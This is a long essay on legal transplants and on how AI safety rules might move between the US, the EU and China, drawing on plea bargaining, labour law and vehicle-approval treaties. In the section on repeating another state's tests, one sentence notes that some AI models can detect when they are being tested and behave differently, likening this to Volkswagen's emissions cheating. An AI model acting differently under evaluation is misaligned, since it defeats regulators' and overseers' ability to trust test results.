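German judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers began making secret deals in the 1970s, while an American scholar was still describing Germany as a land without plea bargaining. The first article about the practice appeared in 1982 under the pseudonym "Deal". The German judge is usually one of the two main negotiators, whereas an American judge mostly approves what the parties bring. German defence lawyers also bargain from a stronger position than American ones because they can read the prosecution's whole file. Parliament added the practice to the criminal procedure code in 2009, and the Constitutional Court ruled in 2013 that judges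 could make no deals outside that statute.

The Italian code avoids the word "guilty" in its version of plea bargaining. The official name is the application of a penalty at the parties' request, according to *Trial Waiver Systems in Europe*, a report by the Italian prisoners' rights group Antigone. *Criminal justice reform, Americanization, and conviction without trial in Argentina*, a case study of Santa Fe province, describes the law on the books there as a "weak Americanization" that mixed adoption with local innovation. In 2004, France added a form of guilty plea that can lead to prison, which is closer to the American original.

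Langer prefers to call all this translation. He thinks "transplant" suggests that the thing stays the same, while "irritant" loses the comparison with the original, since an irritant need not come from abroad. A translated text can differ from the original because the translator chose to change it or because the two languages don't match. The same holds for laws. French reformers chose to keep prison out of their first version. By contrast, the drafters of Italy's 1989 code wanted an American-style trial in which the parties produce the evidence. They let judges call for more only if it was absolutely necessary. American judges have a similar power and rarely use it, but Italian judges were used to running inquiries, so they read the exception broadly and ordered new evidence.

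Langer concluded that American influence was making the four countries less like one another, and in *Quince años después* (Langer, 2018) he still thought this was true. Italy had moved closer than Germany to the idea of a trial as a contest. Bargaining in Germany had made the judge a manager trying to dispose of cases quickly, rather than an umpire or an investigator.

The German evidence is weaker than it looks, because Langer himself thinks the practice arose more from practical need than from deep American influence. Watson's supporters can also point out that the basic idea spread widely. The campaign group Fair Trials surveyed 90 countries and found that 19 had a formal way of convicting people without a full trial in 1990, and 66 had one by 2017. Most of those countries now have a faster route to conviction, though its name may vary.

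### Safety, security and *anquan*

AI rules also pose a problem of translation between languages. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety and security. The national committee that writes most of China's AI safety standards calls itself a cybersecurity committee in English, and in 2024 it published an *AI Safety Governance Framework*. The Chinese names of both the committee and the framework contain *anquan*.

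Suppose that Chinese drafters copied an American duty to carry out a safety assessment of each frontier model. The obvious translation is *anquan pinggu*, which is already the name of the assessment the Cyberspace Administration requires before a chatbot's launch. A national standard in force since November 2025 lists 31 risks for chatbot providers to control. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", such as incitement to subvert state power. Others include discrimination and breaches of people's rights. A Chinese company would have every reason to start from that list. An American company would more likely test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, yet both could truthfully report that they had done a safety assessment.

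*Law, Language and Knowledge*, a study of transplants from a cultural perspective, argues that a borrowed concept can work uniformly only if both systems share a frame of meaning. But vocabulary explains less of the difference in meaning than it seems to. Like Chinese, German has one word, *Sicherheit*, for safety and security, and German engineers can still distinguish the two. Chinese can also make the distinction when necessary. The Chinese texts of the International Atomic Energy Agency use *he anquan* for nuclear safety and *he anbao* for nuclear security. The 2024 framework also covers weapons and the loss of human control over AI, so *anquan* is broad enough to include the risks that worry Californians.

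A Chinese safety assessment focuses on political content because the Cyberspace Administration's main job is to police the internet. This fits Teubner better than Legrand. The meaning of "safety" depends on one agency's work, so it could change if another agency took over.

### Where practice should diverge most

On this view, the three systems will apply similar AI texts differently, and the differences will be largest where a duty rests on an open-ended standard. Words such as "reasonable", "appropriate" and "material" leave the interpreter to decide nearly everything the duty requires. If all three systems required developers to take reasonable precautions against catastrophic risk, an American jury would ask what a careful company would have done. The EU's AI Office would probably look to its Code of Practice, and a Chinese official to national standards and current party policy.

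Numerical thresholds should be easier to move between legal systems. A threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations means nearly the same thing in Brussels and Beijing, although someone still has to decide which computation counts, for instance whether to include what was used to generate synthetic training data.

In Teubner's version, companies will also react in ways the drafters did not intend. A duty to record bad test results might be routine in a country where only the regulator sees them. In the United States, where a plaintiff's lawyer might obtain the results through discovery, the same duty could lead companies to run fewer tests or put lawyers in charge of them.

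Only evidence from practice could refute this view, because Legrand and Teubner both expect the statutes to look alike. Their prediction would fail if regulators in two of these systems applied the same open-ended duty to the same model, required much the same tests and reached the same verdict without a common court or agreed guidance.

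## The view that it depends on the receiving country's politics and institutions

Watson and Legrand both made claims about borrowed rules in general. Other scholars try to explain why some borrowed rules work and others don't. Otto Kahn-Freund made the best-known attempt in a 1973 lecture. He had been a labour judge in Berlin until the Nazis dismissed him in 1933, and he later taught comparative law at Oxford.

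Kahn-Freund (1974), in *On Uses and Misuses of Comparative Law*, placed legal rules on a scale from a carburettor, which a mechanic can move from one car to another, to a kidney, which a patient's body may reject. An international standard for shipowners' liability is close to the carburettor, and lawmakers only have to install it properly. Rules that decide who holds power, such as constitutions and court procedure, are close to the kidney, and the receiving country may reject them.

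Kahn-Freund took the problem from Montesquieu, who wrote in 1748 that one nation's laws would suit another only by great coincidence. Montesquieu's reasons included climate, soil, trade, religion, customs and the form of government. Kahn-Freund thought most of these no longer mattered much among industrial countries, where people lived in similar flats, did similar jobs and had similar accidents. Even divorce law was moving between countries. England had taken details of its 1969 reform from Australia and New Zealand. But Ireland's constitution still banned divorce, which he attributed to the political power of the Catholic hierarchy.

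He argued that politics had meanwhile become a bigger obstacle. Dictatorships and democracies make decisions differently, and so do presidential and parliamentary democracies. Above all, organised groups such as employers, unions and churches had gained influence over which laws passed and survived. He wanted lawmakers to ask whether a foreign rule depends on a distribution of power that their own country doesn't share, and whether the organised groups at home would accept it.

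Lawyers are one of these groups. Britain adopted international rules on bills of lading, the documents that cover goods at sea, but refused the Geneva conventions of 1930 and 1931 on bills of exchange and cheques. Kahn-Freund blamed the legal profession, which was proud of Britain's 1882 code and disliked a rule that could protect an honest buyer despite a forgery. In the nineteenth century, liberals brought the English jury to France and Germany. Lawyers there hated it, and both countries eventually replaced it with panels of judges and lay people who decide together.

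Kahn-Freund concluded that legal procedure rarely moves between countries. The later spread of plea bargaining counts against that conclusion, but it fits his larger argument that transfer depends on the receiving country's politics and institutions, because the judges and prosecutors who run criminal procedure wanted plea bargaining.

According to Bakardjieva Engelbrekt, Watson replied that lawmakers could borrow a foreign rule successfully without knowing or caring about the politics behind it. This addresses Kahn-Freund's first question better than his second, which concerns the lawmaker's own country. Bakardjieva Engelbrekt also suggests, as Teubner had, that the Cold War partly explains Kahn-Freund's emphasis on politics. Kahn-Freund had said that moving laws between East and West Germany seemed ludicrous for purely political reasons. In 1990, after the politics had changed, East Germany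 adopted nearly all of West German law at once. It also got West German judges and officials, so the case doesn't show that the laws could have worked without them.

### Britain's Industrial Relations Act

Kahn-Freund's main example was a statute that a Conservative government passed in 1971 to bring order to British industrial relations. He doubted that any British Act owed more to foreign models. American law inspired its provisions on treating collective agreements as binding contracts, restricting the closed shop (a workplace that employs only union members), and choosing which union an employer must deal with. American law also inspired the cooling-off periods and compulsory ballots for strikes that threatened to cause a national emergency. The system of registering unions owed something to Australia.

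Kahn-Freund thought these rules had lost the conditions that made them work. An American collective agreement was usually a formal document covering one plant, while British employers and unions bargained more or less continuously and relied on unwritten customs. Australian unions had to register to take full part in compulsory arbitration, a system Britain didn't have. The US Congress had let an independent board decide which union should represent which workers. The British Act gave that choice to a new court, although Kahn-Freund saw it as a policy decision for which ministers should answer to Parliament.

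The Trades Union Congress fought the Act, telling its member unions not to register and expelling twenty that did. Employers showed little enthusiasm for it, and most agreed with their unions to make their collective agreements unenforceable in court. The government ordered a strike ballot only once, in a railway dispute in 1972, and the workers backed industrial action by more than five to one. That summer the new court jailed five dockers for defying its orders, but they were freed within a week as strikes spread. Labour returned to office in 1974, and Parliament repealed the Act that July.

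When Parliament repealed the Act, it kept workers' right to complain of unfair dismissal. Kahn-Freund had said that rules protecting individual workers move much more easily than rules about unions and strikes. He called this right a very diluted version of German law. A German court could order an employer to take a worker back, but a British tribunal could at first only recommend this and award money, because English judges had long refused to enforce an employment contract against either side. Soon after the repeal, Parliament let tribunals order reinstatement as well.

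The contrast is good evidence, since both sets of rules entered the same country in the same statute. But Kahn-Freund was partly explaining a failure he could already see. He had also sat on a royal commission that advised against making collective agreements legally binding, so he was hardly neutral. And the Act's foreign origins may not have caused the failure, since union opposition had already led a Labour government to drop its own plans for a strike law in 1969.

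Later events help to separate the two explanations. Since 1984, a British union that calls a strike without a secret ballot has risked being sued, and the unions, much weaker by then, learned to comply. In 1999 a Labour government revived the American idea that an official body should decide which workers form a bargaining unit and whether their employer must recognise a union. It gave the decision to an independent committee, much the arrangement Kahn-Freund thought unsuited to a parliamentary system. This time the unions wanted the law, and it lasted. The attitude of organised groups therefore seems to have mattered more than the rule's fit with the constitution.

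The International Labour Organization had already allowed for such differences when it wrote its standards. Its conventions set out the freedom to join a union in strict terms, but on collective bargaining they only require states to take "measures appropriate to national conditions" where necessary.

### A study of 49 countries

Kahn-Freund argued from examples, while Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard, in *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect* (2001), tried to measure whether the way a country receives foreign law affects how well its legal institutions work. They were responding to the "legal origin" economists, who had found that the written laws of common-law countries protect investors better. Some readers had concluded from this that poorer countries should import common law.

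Berkowitz and colleagues thought demand for a law mattered more. People will use a law, and support the courts that apply it, only if it makes sense where they live. Judges and lawyers can't improve a law they don't understand. They therefore sorted countries by what happened when each first acquired a comprehensive formal legal order, usually in the nineteenth century.

| Group | Countries | How they got their law | Examples |
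|---|---|---|---|
| Origins | 10 | Developed it mainly at home | France, Germany, United Kingdom, United States |
| Receptive transplants | 11 | Adapted foreign law, or had a population that already knew its basic principles | Japan, Chile, Australia, Belgium |
| Unreceptive transplants | 28 | Neither | Colombia, India, Turkey, Singapore |

A country could count as adapting a law without changing much of it, if it had made an informed choice. Japan counted because its judges had introduced Western ideas gradually, and its drafters had started from French law before settling on a mainly German model with room for local custom. Colombia copied a Spanish commercial code of 1829 almost blindly. Its legislators left out the rule that new corporations needed state approval, then restored it decades later, when most other countries had relaxed theirs. The records of their debates contain no explanation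 for either decision.

Familiarity could come from a shared legal history or from migration. Belgium kept the French codes after Napoleon's fall and later based its own on them. Australia counts as familiar with English law because English settlers brought it with them.

Berkowitz and colleagues measured what they called legality using five scores from 1980 to 1995. These covered the efficiency of the judiciary, the rule of law, the absence of corruption, the risk that a government would seize property, and the risk that it would break its contracts. Each score ran from 0 to 10, with higher meaning better. The researchers combined the five into one index with a standard statistical method that picks weights to keep as much of the variation between countries as possible. The average country scored 16.1 on the index, the lowest 8.5 and the highest 21.9.

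Their main estimate, after they had dropped the factors that made no detectable difference, was:

legality = 16.7 − 3.0 (if an unreceptive transplant) − 2.1 (if in the French legal family) + 4.3 (if a member of the OECD, the club of mostly rich countries)

The equation, which accounts for 74% of the variation in scores, predicts about 21 for an OECD member that developed its own law in the English tradition and under 12 for an unreceptive country outside the OECD with French law. Receptive countries that imported their law did as well as countries that developed their own, and the German and Scandinavian legal families did as well as the English one. Berkowitz and colleagues also tested whether legal family alone could explain the scores, and firmly rejected that explanation.

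Countries in the English legal family had stronger shareholder rights in their written laws than those in the French family, scoring 4.0 against 2.3 on an index of such rights. Receptive and unreceptive countries did not differ significantly in either shareholder or creditor rights. Legal family thus predicted the content of written law in this field, but how a country received its law better predicted whether its legal institutions worked.

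Reception also affected national income, though only through legality. Berkowitz and colleagues estimated that if Colombia had been receptive, its income per head in 1994 would have been about $3,785 instead of $1,400. When they repeated the analysis with scores for 1997 and 1998, the penalty for unreceptive transplants grew from 70% to 87% of a standard deviation. The penalty for French law shrank from 48% to 35% and fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

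### How much weight the study can bear

The sample is small, and its grouping of countries largely matches OECD membership. Of the 21 origins and receptive transplants, 18 belonged to the OECD, while 24 of the 28 unreceptive transplants did not. Separating the effect of reception from that of OECD membership therefore depends heavily on seven exceptions: Argentina, Chile and Israel in the first group, and Greece, Portugal, Spain and Turkey in the second.

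The scores are also largely based on raters' judgements. Raters may assume that a rich country has good courts, and the index does track income very closely. Bakardjieva Engelbrekt criticises such figures as second-hand data, which researchers often take from think tanks and interest groups that have already processed them.

Berkowitz and colleagues coded the countries themselves, knowing which ones now had good institutions. Some of their choices are debatable. They coded Hong Kong as unreceptive, although its ordinance of 1844 applied English law except where local circumstances made it unsuitable, which looks like adaptation. They also coded Singapore as unreceptive. Both places became known for effective commercial courts, so these choices are at least evidence that the coders didn't fit the categories to the results. The two cases also suggest that a country can recover from a bad start.

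Giving each country a single classification also hides many differences among its borrowed laws. Turkey counts as unreceptive, although the contract law it borrowed from Switzerland worked well. A regulator who wants to borrow one rule needs to know about these differences.

The colonial cases resemble AI policy least. In Australia, Canada and New Zealand, English law was familiar to the settlers, who were taking land from people who had their own laws. Settlers also brought money, schools and habits of government, any of which might explain these countries' good scores. The study left out socialist countries, including China, and the United States, France and Germany appear only as sources of other countries' law. It includes no case of one major power adopting a single safety rule from another.

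Newer research also supports the general idea that the effect of borrowed rules depends on the receiving country's institutions. In *Legal Reforms and Economic Performance*, Oto-Peralías and Romero-Ávila followed changes in business law between 2006 and 2014. Many countries, particularly those with French civil law, moved their rules towards common-law standards. These reforms had no systematic effect on economic or financial performance, but an exploratory analysis suggested that they worked better where institutions were stronger.

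Legal family may still influence where lawmakers look for rules. Spamann (2010), in *Contemporary Legal Transplants*, found that legal materials continue to spread mainly within legal families. But the evidence from the 49 countries suggests that borrowing from a related system does little to make a rule work.

### Japan's unused duty of loyalty

The 49-country study found Japan to be a model borrower of foreign law, but one of the rules it imported later had almost no effect for a generation. *The Puzzling Divergence of Corporate Law* traces both Japan's Commercial Code and the model act behind most American states' company laws to an Illinois statute of 1933. In 1950, under American occupation, Japan added a duty of loyalty to the code. In the United States, this duty bars directors from putting their own interests ahead of the company's, for instance by taking a business opportunity that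 belongs to it.

In *Re-examining Legal Transplants* (2003), Hideki Kanda and Curtis Milhaupt found that Japanese courts made almost no separate use of the duty for nearly forty years. Japanese law already required directors to act with the care of a good manager, and in 1970 the Supreme Court held that the new duty merely spelled out the old one. Other provisions already dealt with directors who competed with their company or did business with it.

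Kanda and Milhaupt explained the delay by two kinds of fit. Micro-fit is how well a new rule fits the law around it. American judges had developed the duty of loyalty through a long series of lawsuits, while Japan had few such suits. Japanese shareholders had also gained the right to sue directors on the company's behalf in 1950, but they filed fewer than twenty cases in the next forty years. Macro-fit is how well the rule fits the economy and its institutions. Large Japanese companies relied on their main bank to monitor managers and promoted most directors from their long-serving employees, so investors had less need of a legal remedy.

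Courts began to use the duty in the late 1980s, as these arrangements weakened. In 1993 Japan cut the fee for suing directors to a flat 8,200 yen, well under $100, and shareholder suits multiplied. The text of the duty had not changed, but investors now had more reason to rely on it and could do so cheaply.

Borrowed company law seems to take a long time to settle in Japan. McGinty (2022), in *Long Legal Transplants*, describes two decades of reform to the rules on directors' pay as a single, slow transplant. An AI safety rule that nobody uses at first might likewise come to matter later, though the technology may change too fast to leave that much time.

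### Why lawmakers borrow

The reason for borrowing a rule can affect what happens to it afterwards. Jonathan Miller's *A Typology of Legal Transplants* (2003), based mainly on Argentine history, distinguishes four motives. Some lawmakers want to save the cost of drafting, as Watson had said. Some give in to outside pressure. Others follow what Miller called legal entrepreneurs, people who have invested in learning a foreign model and will gain if their country adopts it. Others seek legitimacy, using a respected foreign source to help people accept a rule they might otherwise dispute.

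Argentina's constitution of 1853 drew heavily on the American one in search of legitimacy. Zimmermann describes how this gave a divided country a basis for legal order and helped it win recognition among modern republics. Argentine judges cited American precedents for decades. In 1877, the country's Supreme Court said that Argentina had not created its system of government but had found it already at work elsewhere. The American model's prestige helped lawyers agree on what the constitution meant, but it did not prevent a series of military coups from 1930 onwards.

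People often have more than one motive for borrowing foreign law, as they did when Turkey chose the Swiss codes. A motive also gives some idea of who will look after a rule once it is in force. A drafter in a hurry may lose interest when the bill passes, while an entrepreneur has a reason to stay involved, because knowledge of a foreign model is worth little if it goes unused. Graziadei (2009), in *Legal Transplants and the Frontiers of Legal Knowledge*, finds that research on transplants explains far more about institutions and cultures than about how individuals' actions change the law, and proposes adding explanations based on individuals' actions to the existing ones.

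### Three questions about a borrowed rule

The evidence suggests a short checklist for any AI safety rule that one system might take from another.

1. Who in the receiving system wants the rule, and will they still want it once officials start to apply it?
2. Who loses by it, and can they block it or reduce it to a formality?
3. Which supporting institutions does it need, and does the receiving system have them or something that does the same job?

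Lawmakers could ask the same questions about a rule they wrote themselves, but the questions are easier to overlook with a borrowed rule, because the institutions it relies on seldom appear in its text. For example, Japan adopted the American duty of loyalty without any text explaining that the rule needed shareholders who could afford to sue.

The checklist's weakness is that anyone who already knows whether a rule worked can find a group that wanted it or a missing institution to explain the result. *Why Legal Transplants?* (2019) criticizes research on transplants for examining power only superficially and calls for ways to measure it. For a new AI rule, it is safest to answer the checklist's questions before the results are known, using evidence such as budgets, staff numbers, lobbying records and past enforcement.

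### Where AI rules should take hold

On this view, AI rules will transfer to a country where someone wants them and the supporting institutions exist, whatever its legal family. An incident-reporting duty could work in China if its regulator wants the reports and has people to read them, but could fail in an American state whose agency has neither the interest nor the staff.

Technical parts of a rule should move most easily. A definition of a frontier model or a method for testing one is fairly close to Kahn-Freund's carburettor. A power to stop a company from releasing a model is closer to his kidney, because it takes a decision away from whoever now makes it. China has borrowed European rules for companies, which suggests that one-party rule does not generally prevent borrowing. But Kahn-Freund would have expected strong resistance in China to any AI rule that let an independent court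 or auditor overrule party officials.

Illinois's audit duty, which begins in 2028, will test this view within a single legal family. If there are too few competent auditors, or nobody acts on their findings, the common-law tradition that Illinois shares with California should be of little help.

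## The view that countries can coordinate without copying each other's rules

Watson, Legrand and Kahn-Freund argued about what happens to a rule after another country enacts it. Some scholars and many regulators think countries often don't need to enact each other's rules, because they need only compatible results and can reach them through quite different laws. Suppose a new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. A Californian developer might hold it back for fear of lawsuits, and a Chinese developer might hold it back because the Cyberspace Administration refused to clear it. The public would be about equally safe either way.

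"Compatible" can mean that two countries reach a similar level of safety, or only that a company can use the same tests and documents in both. Officials can check documents far more easily than levels of safety, so most attempts at coordination start with documents.

### Trying different rules and comparing the results

*Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) contrasts two accounts of how the EU's AI Act might influence the rest of the world. Under the Brussels Effect, the EU sets the standard and other governments and companies follow it. Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin's theory of experimentalist governance instead describes several jurisdictions that share a broad aim, such as safe AI, but don't know which rules will achieve it. Each tries its own rules, watches how the others' rules perform, and copies what works if its circumstances are similar enough. No jurisdiction sets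 the standard for the rest, and their rules may converge over time or stay different because their circumstances do.

Crum treats the two accounts as points on a spectrum and thinks the AI Act fits the experimentalist one better. One reason is that the Act tells developers to manage risks and document their choices but leaves most of the detail to standards bodies and codes of practice, which draw on experience from outside Europe. Crum also doubts that any other country would copy the Act's split between national and central supervision. He adds that companies can easily adapt AI applications to each market, which removes a condition for the Brussels Effect.

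That last argument is more convincing for applications than for frontier models, which cost too much to train separately for each market. The point about open wording is stronger, because a legislature that copied the Act would adopt its duties without the codes and standards that define what they require.

Crum was making a forecast before much of the Act applied, and he had little evidence of governments learning from each other. He took the AI statement from the February 2025 Paris summit as a sign of broad agreement on aims. China and every EU member state supported it, but the United States and Britain declined to sign.

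Experimentalism also requires some common way to measure results, so that countries can learn from each other's rules. If the EU and California test models differently and the EU finds fewer dangerous ones, nobody can tell whether its rules work better or its tests are easier to pass.

### From shared tests to certified countries

Governments can choose among several legal devices for coordination. The table puts the least ambitious first.

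| Device | What one state accepts from another | What it could look like for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Shared test methods | Nothing, but both measure in the same way | Two regulators use one protocol to test whether a model helps people make pathogens |
| Mutual recognition of test results | Test reports, as evidence for its own decision | The EU's AI Office relies on an American laboratory's report, then decides for itself |
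| Equivalence of whole regimes | Compliance with the other state's law in place of its own | A developer that follows an American law counts as complying with the AI Act |
| Certification of jurisdictions | An international body's finding that the other state regulates well enough | Developers in certified countries may sell their AI products abroad |

Mutual recognition of test results already works well for chemicals. Since 1981, OECD members have had to accept each other's safety data if the laboratory followed the organisation's test guidelines and its rules on good laboratory practice. Government inspectors check the laboratories. A pesticide maker can therefore run a toxicity study once, in Ohio, and submit it in France. The French authorities have to accept the data, but they can still ban the pesticide.

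Equivalence goes further, because the accepting state accepts foreign law in place of its own, as the EU did when it decided that Japan protects personal data adequately. States often grant equivalence on their own initiative and can withdraw it for unrelated reasons. In 2019 the EU let its recognition of Swiss stock exchanges lapse during a dispute over its wider relations with Switzerland, although nobody had shown that Swiss supervision had worsened.

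Robert Trager, Ben Harack and colleagues made the most ambitious proposal, jurisdictional certification, in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). A new international organisation would check whether countries, rather than companies, met minimum standards for overseeing AI. Member states would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell them specialised chips. Each country would keep its own regulators and courts. The United States similarly restricts airlines from countries whose aviation safety oversight it judges inadequate.

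The import ban would put pressure on a small country that hoped to attract developers with lax rules. It would put much less pressure on the United States or China, because other countries would have to give up American or Chinese AI to enforce it.

### Two ways to approve a car

Cars are the best test of this view, because Europe and the United States regulate them in nearly opposite ways. A European carmaker needs a national authority's approval before it sells a new model. It submits documents and sample vehicles, testers check them against the rules, and the authority grants a type approval that covers every car of that design. The European Transport Safety Council's *Comparative Overview EU-US Vehicle Standards* explains that American carmakers certify their own cars and sell them without prior approval. The federal safety agency, NHTSA, buys some of the cars, tests them and can order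 a recall. Injured people can sue the maker even if the car met every federal standard.

In March 1958, West Germany proposed that European countries recognise each other's approvals of vehicle equipment and parts, according to the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE, 2000). The resulting agreement began with headlamps. When one member approves a part under a UN regulation, the other members that apply that regulation accept the approval. This suited countries that already had authorities to issue approvals, but the United States had no approvals to exchange. NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, explained in the Federal Register (2000) that its enforcement procedures ruled out mutual recognition, and that the 1958 forum had been mainly European.

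The United States, the European Community and Japan therefore led the negotiation of a parallel treaty, the United Nations' *Agreement concerning the Establishing of Global Technical Regulations for Wheeled Vehicles* (1998). Its members write common technical regulations, each of which must include a test method for showing compliance. The treaty defines both type approval and self-certification but does not require either.

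A single objection can block a new regulation. A member that votes for a regulation must put it through its own lawmaking process, but can still decide not to adopt it if it gives the UN its reasons. A member can also apply equivalence to a single rule by "accepting" a regulation without "adopting" it, which means admitting products that comply with the regulation while leaving its own law unchanged.

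The EU belongs to both agreements, having joined the 1958 agreement in 1998 and the newer one in 2000, according to the European Commission (2025). The United States and China belong only to the newer one. The United Nations lists the United States as the first country to sign it, in June 1998, and China as a party since October 2000. China requires government approval before a car goes on sale, as Europe does, so this requirement doesn't explain why it stayed out of the 1958 agreement. Joining would have meant accepting foreign authorities' approvals of vehicles, and China probably preferred to approve them itself.

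### How far countries adopted the global regulations

The 1998 agreement had produced more than twenty global regulations by April 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *A-LCA* (2026), a page on a website that tracks vehicle rules, listed a draft amendment to No. 21 that month. Countries have been much slower to put the regulations into national law. The United States acted fairly quickly on the first, which covers door locks, and amended its own standard in February 2007, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Door Locks and Door Retention Components* (2010). In 2008, members agreed on tests of how badly the front of a car injures a pedestrian's head and legs, but NHTSA did not propose adding them to American law until September 2024. By then, the EU had required pedestrian protection of this kind for almost nineteen years.

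Members have also neglected the yearly reports they owe on each regulation they have not yet decided on. The secretariat reminded all of them in November 2025, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Situation on priorities and proposals to develop UN GTRs* (2025).

An article in the Product Safety & Liability Reporter (2014) blamed American procedure for the country's difficulty in carrying out at home the harmonisation it supports abroad. American agencies are largely closed to outside recommendations and international cooperation until they publish a formal proposal. When the agreement began, American consumer groups raised the opposite concern with NHTSA, that officials in Geneva might settle a rule's content before the American public could comment, making the later consultation a formality.

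In August 2025 the EU and the United States went further and said they intended to recognise each other's car standards. The ETSC comparison lists many EU safety requirements that American law lacks, including systems that keep a car in its lane and warn a drowsy driver. But the American rule on automatic emergency braking, due in 2029, is stricter than the European one. A state that recognises all of another's standards therefore has to accept products that lack some of the protections its own law requires.

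### The driverless-car rules of 2026

CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that members of the two agreements adopted identical rules for fully driverless vehicles in separate votes on the same day in June 2026. Under the 1958 agreement, a country will have to admit driverless vehicles that another member has approved. The United Nations (2026) gave those members six months from 30 July to object, and the rules will fail if more than a fifth of them do. The United States and China were among the 13 countries that voted to add the rules to the 1998 agreement, which does not require members to accept each other's approvals.

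The rules require a manufacturer to run an audited safety management system, test its vehicles in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and monitor them after sale. The manufacturer must show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). It sets out its evidence in a "safety case", a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough. A European authority can review the safety case before sale, and an American manufacturer could use the same argument to support its own certification. The drafters also adjusted the wording for countries without type approval. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises one late amendment to the 1998 version, which replaced a reference to the "approval authority" with the neutral word "assessment".

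Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China is now writing mandatory national standards based on the global text, with more detailed requirements. Before the vote, Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) predicted that the United States would almost certainly not enact the text, though manufacturers might adopt it as a benchmark. Federal law requires vehicle safety standards to be specific and objective, but the global text mostly describes good driving in general terms. This general wording let the text fit both approval systems but made it harder to turn into an American standard.

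The vehicle agreements support a narrower claim than "coordination without copying". Countries did copy, since they wrote a common technical text and some of them enacted it. But they kept their own rules on who checks the car, when, and what happens to a manufacturer that breaks the rules. This split between technical requirements and enforcement matches Kahn-Freund's distinction between the carburettor and the kidney.

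### Equivalence clauses in American AI laws

The AI laws of California, New York and Illinois already provide for equivalence, though only with federal rules. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) describes how the clauses work:

1. A state agency designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter.
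2. A developer that wants to use it files a declaration.
3. The state then treats the developer as complying with the matching state duties for as long as it meets the federal standard.

The clauses in California and New York cover only reports of critical safety incidents, while those in Illinois also cover a developer's published safety framework and the independent audit.

The states keep some control under these clauses. They choose which federal standards qualify, and a developer that breaks a designated standard also breaks state law. The state can therefore enforce a rule it didn't write, without waiting for a federal agency to act. Morrison Foerster thinks the clauses may also make a court less likely to find that a future federal law has implicitly overridden the state laws.

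The clauses are a promising model for international coordination mainly because a legislature could reuse their mechanism by replacing "federal" with "foreign" and keeping the rest. But California and the federal government share a constitution, a language and a supreme court, and California's Attorney General can demand documents from a developer in San Francisco far more easily than from one in Hangzhou.

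### Can one state trust another's enforcement?

The main objection to equivalence is that it makes a country's safety depend on officials whom it can't supervise or dismiss. Mutual recognition has the same weakness. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed its diesel cars to limit their emissions properly only during laboratory tests. German officials had approved many of these cars, and the rest of the EU had accepted the approvals, so weak checks in one country affected all the others. The EU later let the European Commission test cars itself and fine their makers.

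Governments have more reason to distrust each other over AI. Zhang describes the Chinese state as an investor in China's AI companies, as well as their supplier and customer. Those ties would make any foreign regulator cautious about trusting a Chinese certificate. China could raise a similar concern about the United States, whose transport department has described its work on driverless cars as part of a race with China.

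The usual reply is that regulators can build trust one task at a time. In 1998 the EU and the United States agreed in principle to rely on each other's inspections of medicine factories. The American drug regulator would not do so until it had assessed each EU country's inspectorate, which took until 2019. Members of the 1958 vehicle agreement share a database of approvals, so an official who doubts a certificate can look it up. The database holds about 153,300 approvals from 23 authorities, according to GlobalAutoRegs. These examples show that trust is possible, but two allies took about twenty years to put the medicines agreement fully into practice.

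Some forms of coordination need little trust, because one country can repeat another's tests. Researchers in West Virginia helped expose Volkswagen's emissions cheating by driving its cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment in the boot. They needed no access to the company or the German authorities.

The same applies to a model that a developer has released, especially if anyone can download it. An American laboratory can run the agreed test on a Chinese model and compare its result with the official one. For this to work, the method has to specify the questions, how hard the testers try to draw out a dangerous ability, what tools they give the model and how many attempts they allow, because all of these affect the result. Some models can also detect when they are being tested and behave differently, as the Volkswagens did.

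Repetition doesn't help when a developer keeps a model for internal use. A foreign regulator would have to rely on the home country's assurances or send inspectors, and neither the United States nor China is likely to admit the other's inspectors to its leading laboratories.

### Tests before duties, and duties before penalties

If this view is right, we should expect the three governments to agree first on how to test frontier models, then on what developers must do about the results, and last, if at all, on penalties. Countries can share a test while each still makes its own legal decisions. A shared duty requires each country to change its law, and a shared penalty would affect how its courts and officials use their power. We should also expect agreement soonest on dangers that all three governments fear, such as biological weapons, and much later, if ever, on the political content that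 makes up much of a Chinese safety assessment.

The driverless-car rules complicate the first part of this prediction. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that their drafters relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. The drafters agreed on what manufacturers should do before anyone had settled exactly how to measure whether a car drives safely enough. Frontier AI may be more like driverless cars in this respect than like door locks, for which engineers could write a precise test. If so, governments might first agree that developers must have a documented safety process, and only later agree on what counts as a good test result.

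The prediction about penalties seems more likely to hold, because after more than sixty years of international vehicle rules, each country still sets its own penalties for carmakers.

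## How far AI safety law has been copied so far

If Watson is right that lawmakers mostly copy what they can find and understand, many of them should have copied the EU AI Act by now. The European Commission published its proposal in April 2021, before most governments had written any rules on AI, and it was available in English, French, Spanish and Portuguese. The Commission also wanted other countries to follow it, as Almada noted in *The EU AI Act in a Global Perspective* (2025).

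### Telling a copy from a coincidence

Shared wording is the best evidence that one law copied another, though both may have copied a third text. Peru and Vietnam both define an AI system much as the EU does, as one that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. But the EU's definition itself follows one that the OECD revised in 2023. The OECD mentioned varying levels of autonomy in a separate sentence at the end, and the EU moved this to the beginning. The Peruvian cabinet office's *Decreto Supremo Nº 115-2025-PCM* (2025) has it at the end, so Peru's drafters were probably copying the OECD. Vietnam's law has it near the beginning, at least in the English summary in Rajah & Tann's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026*, so its drafters were probably copying the EU.

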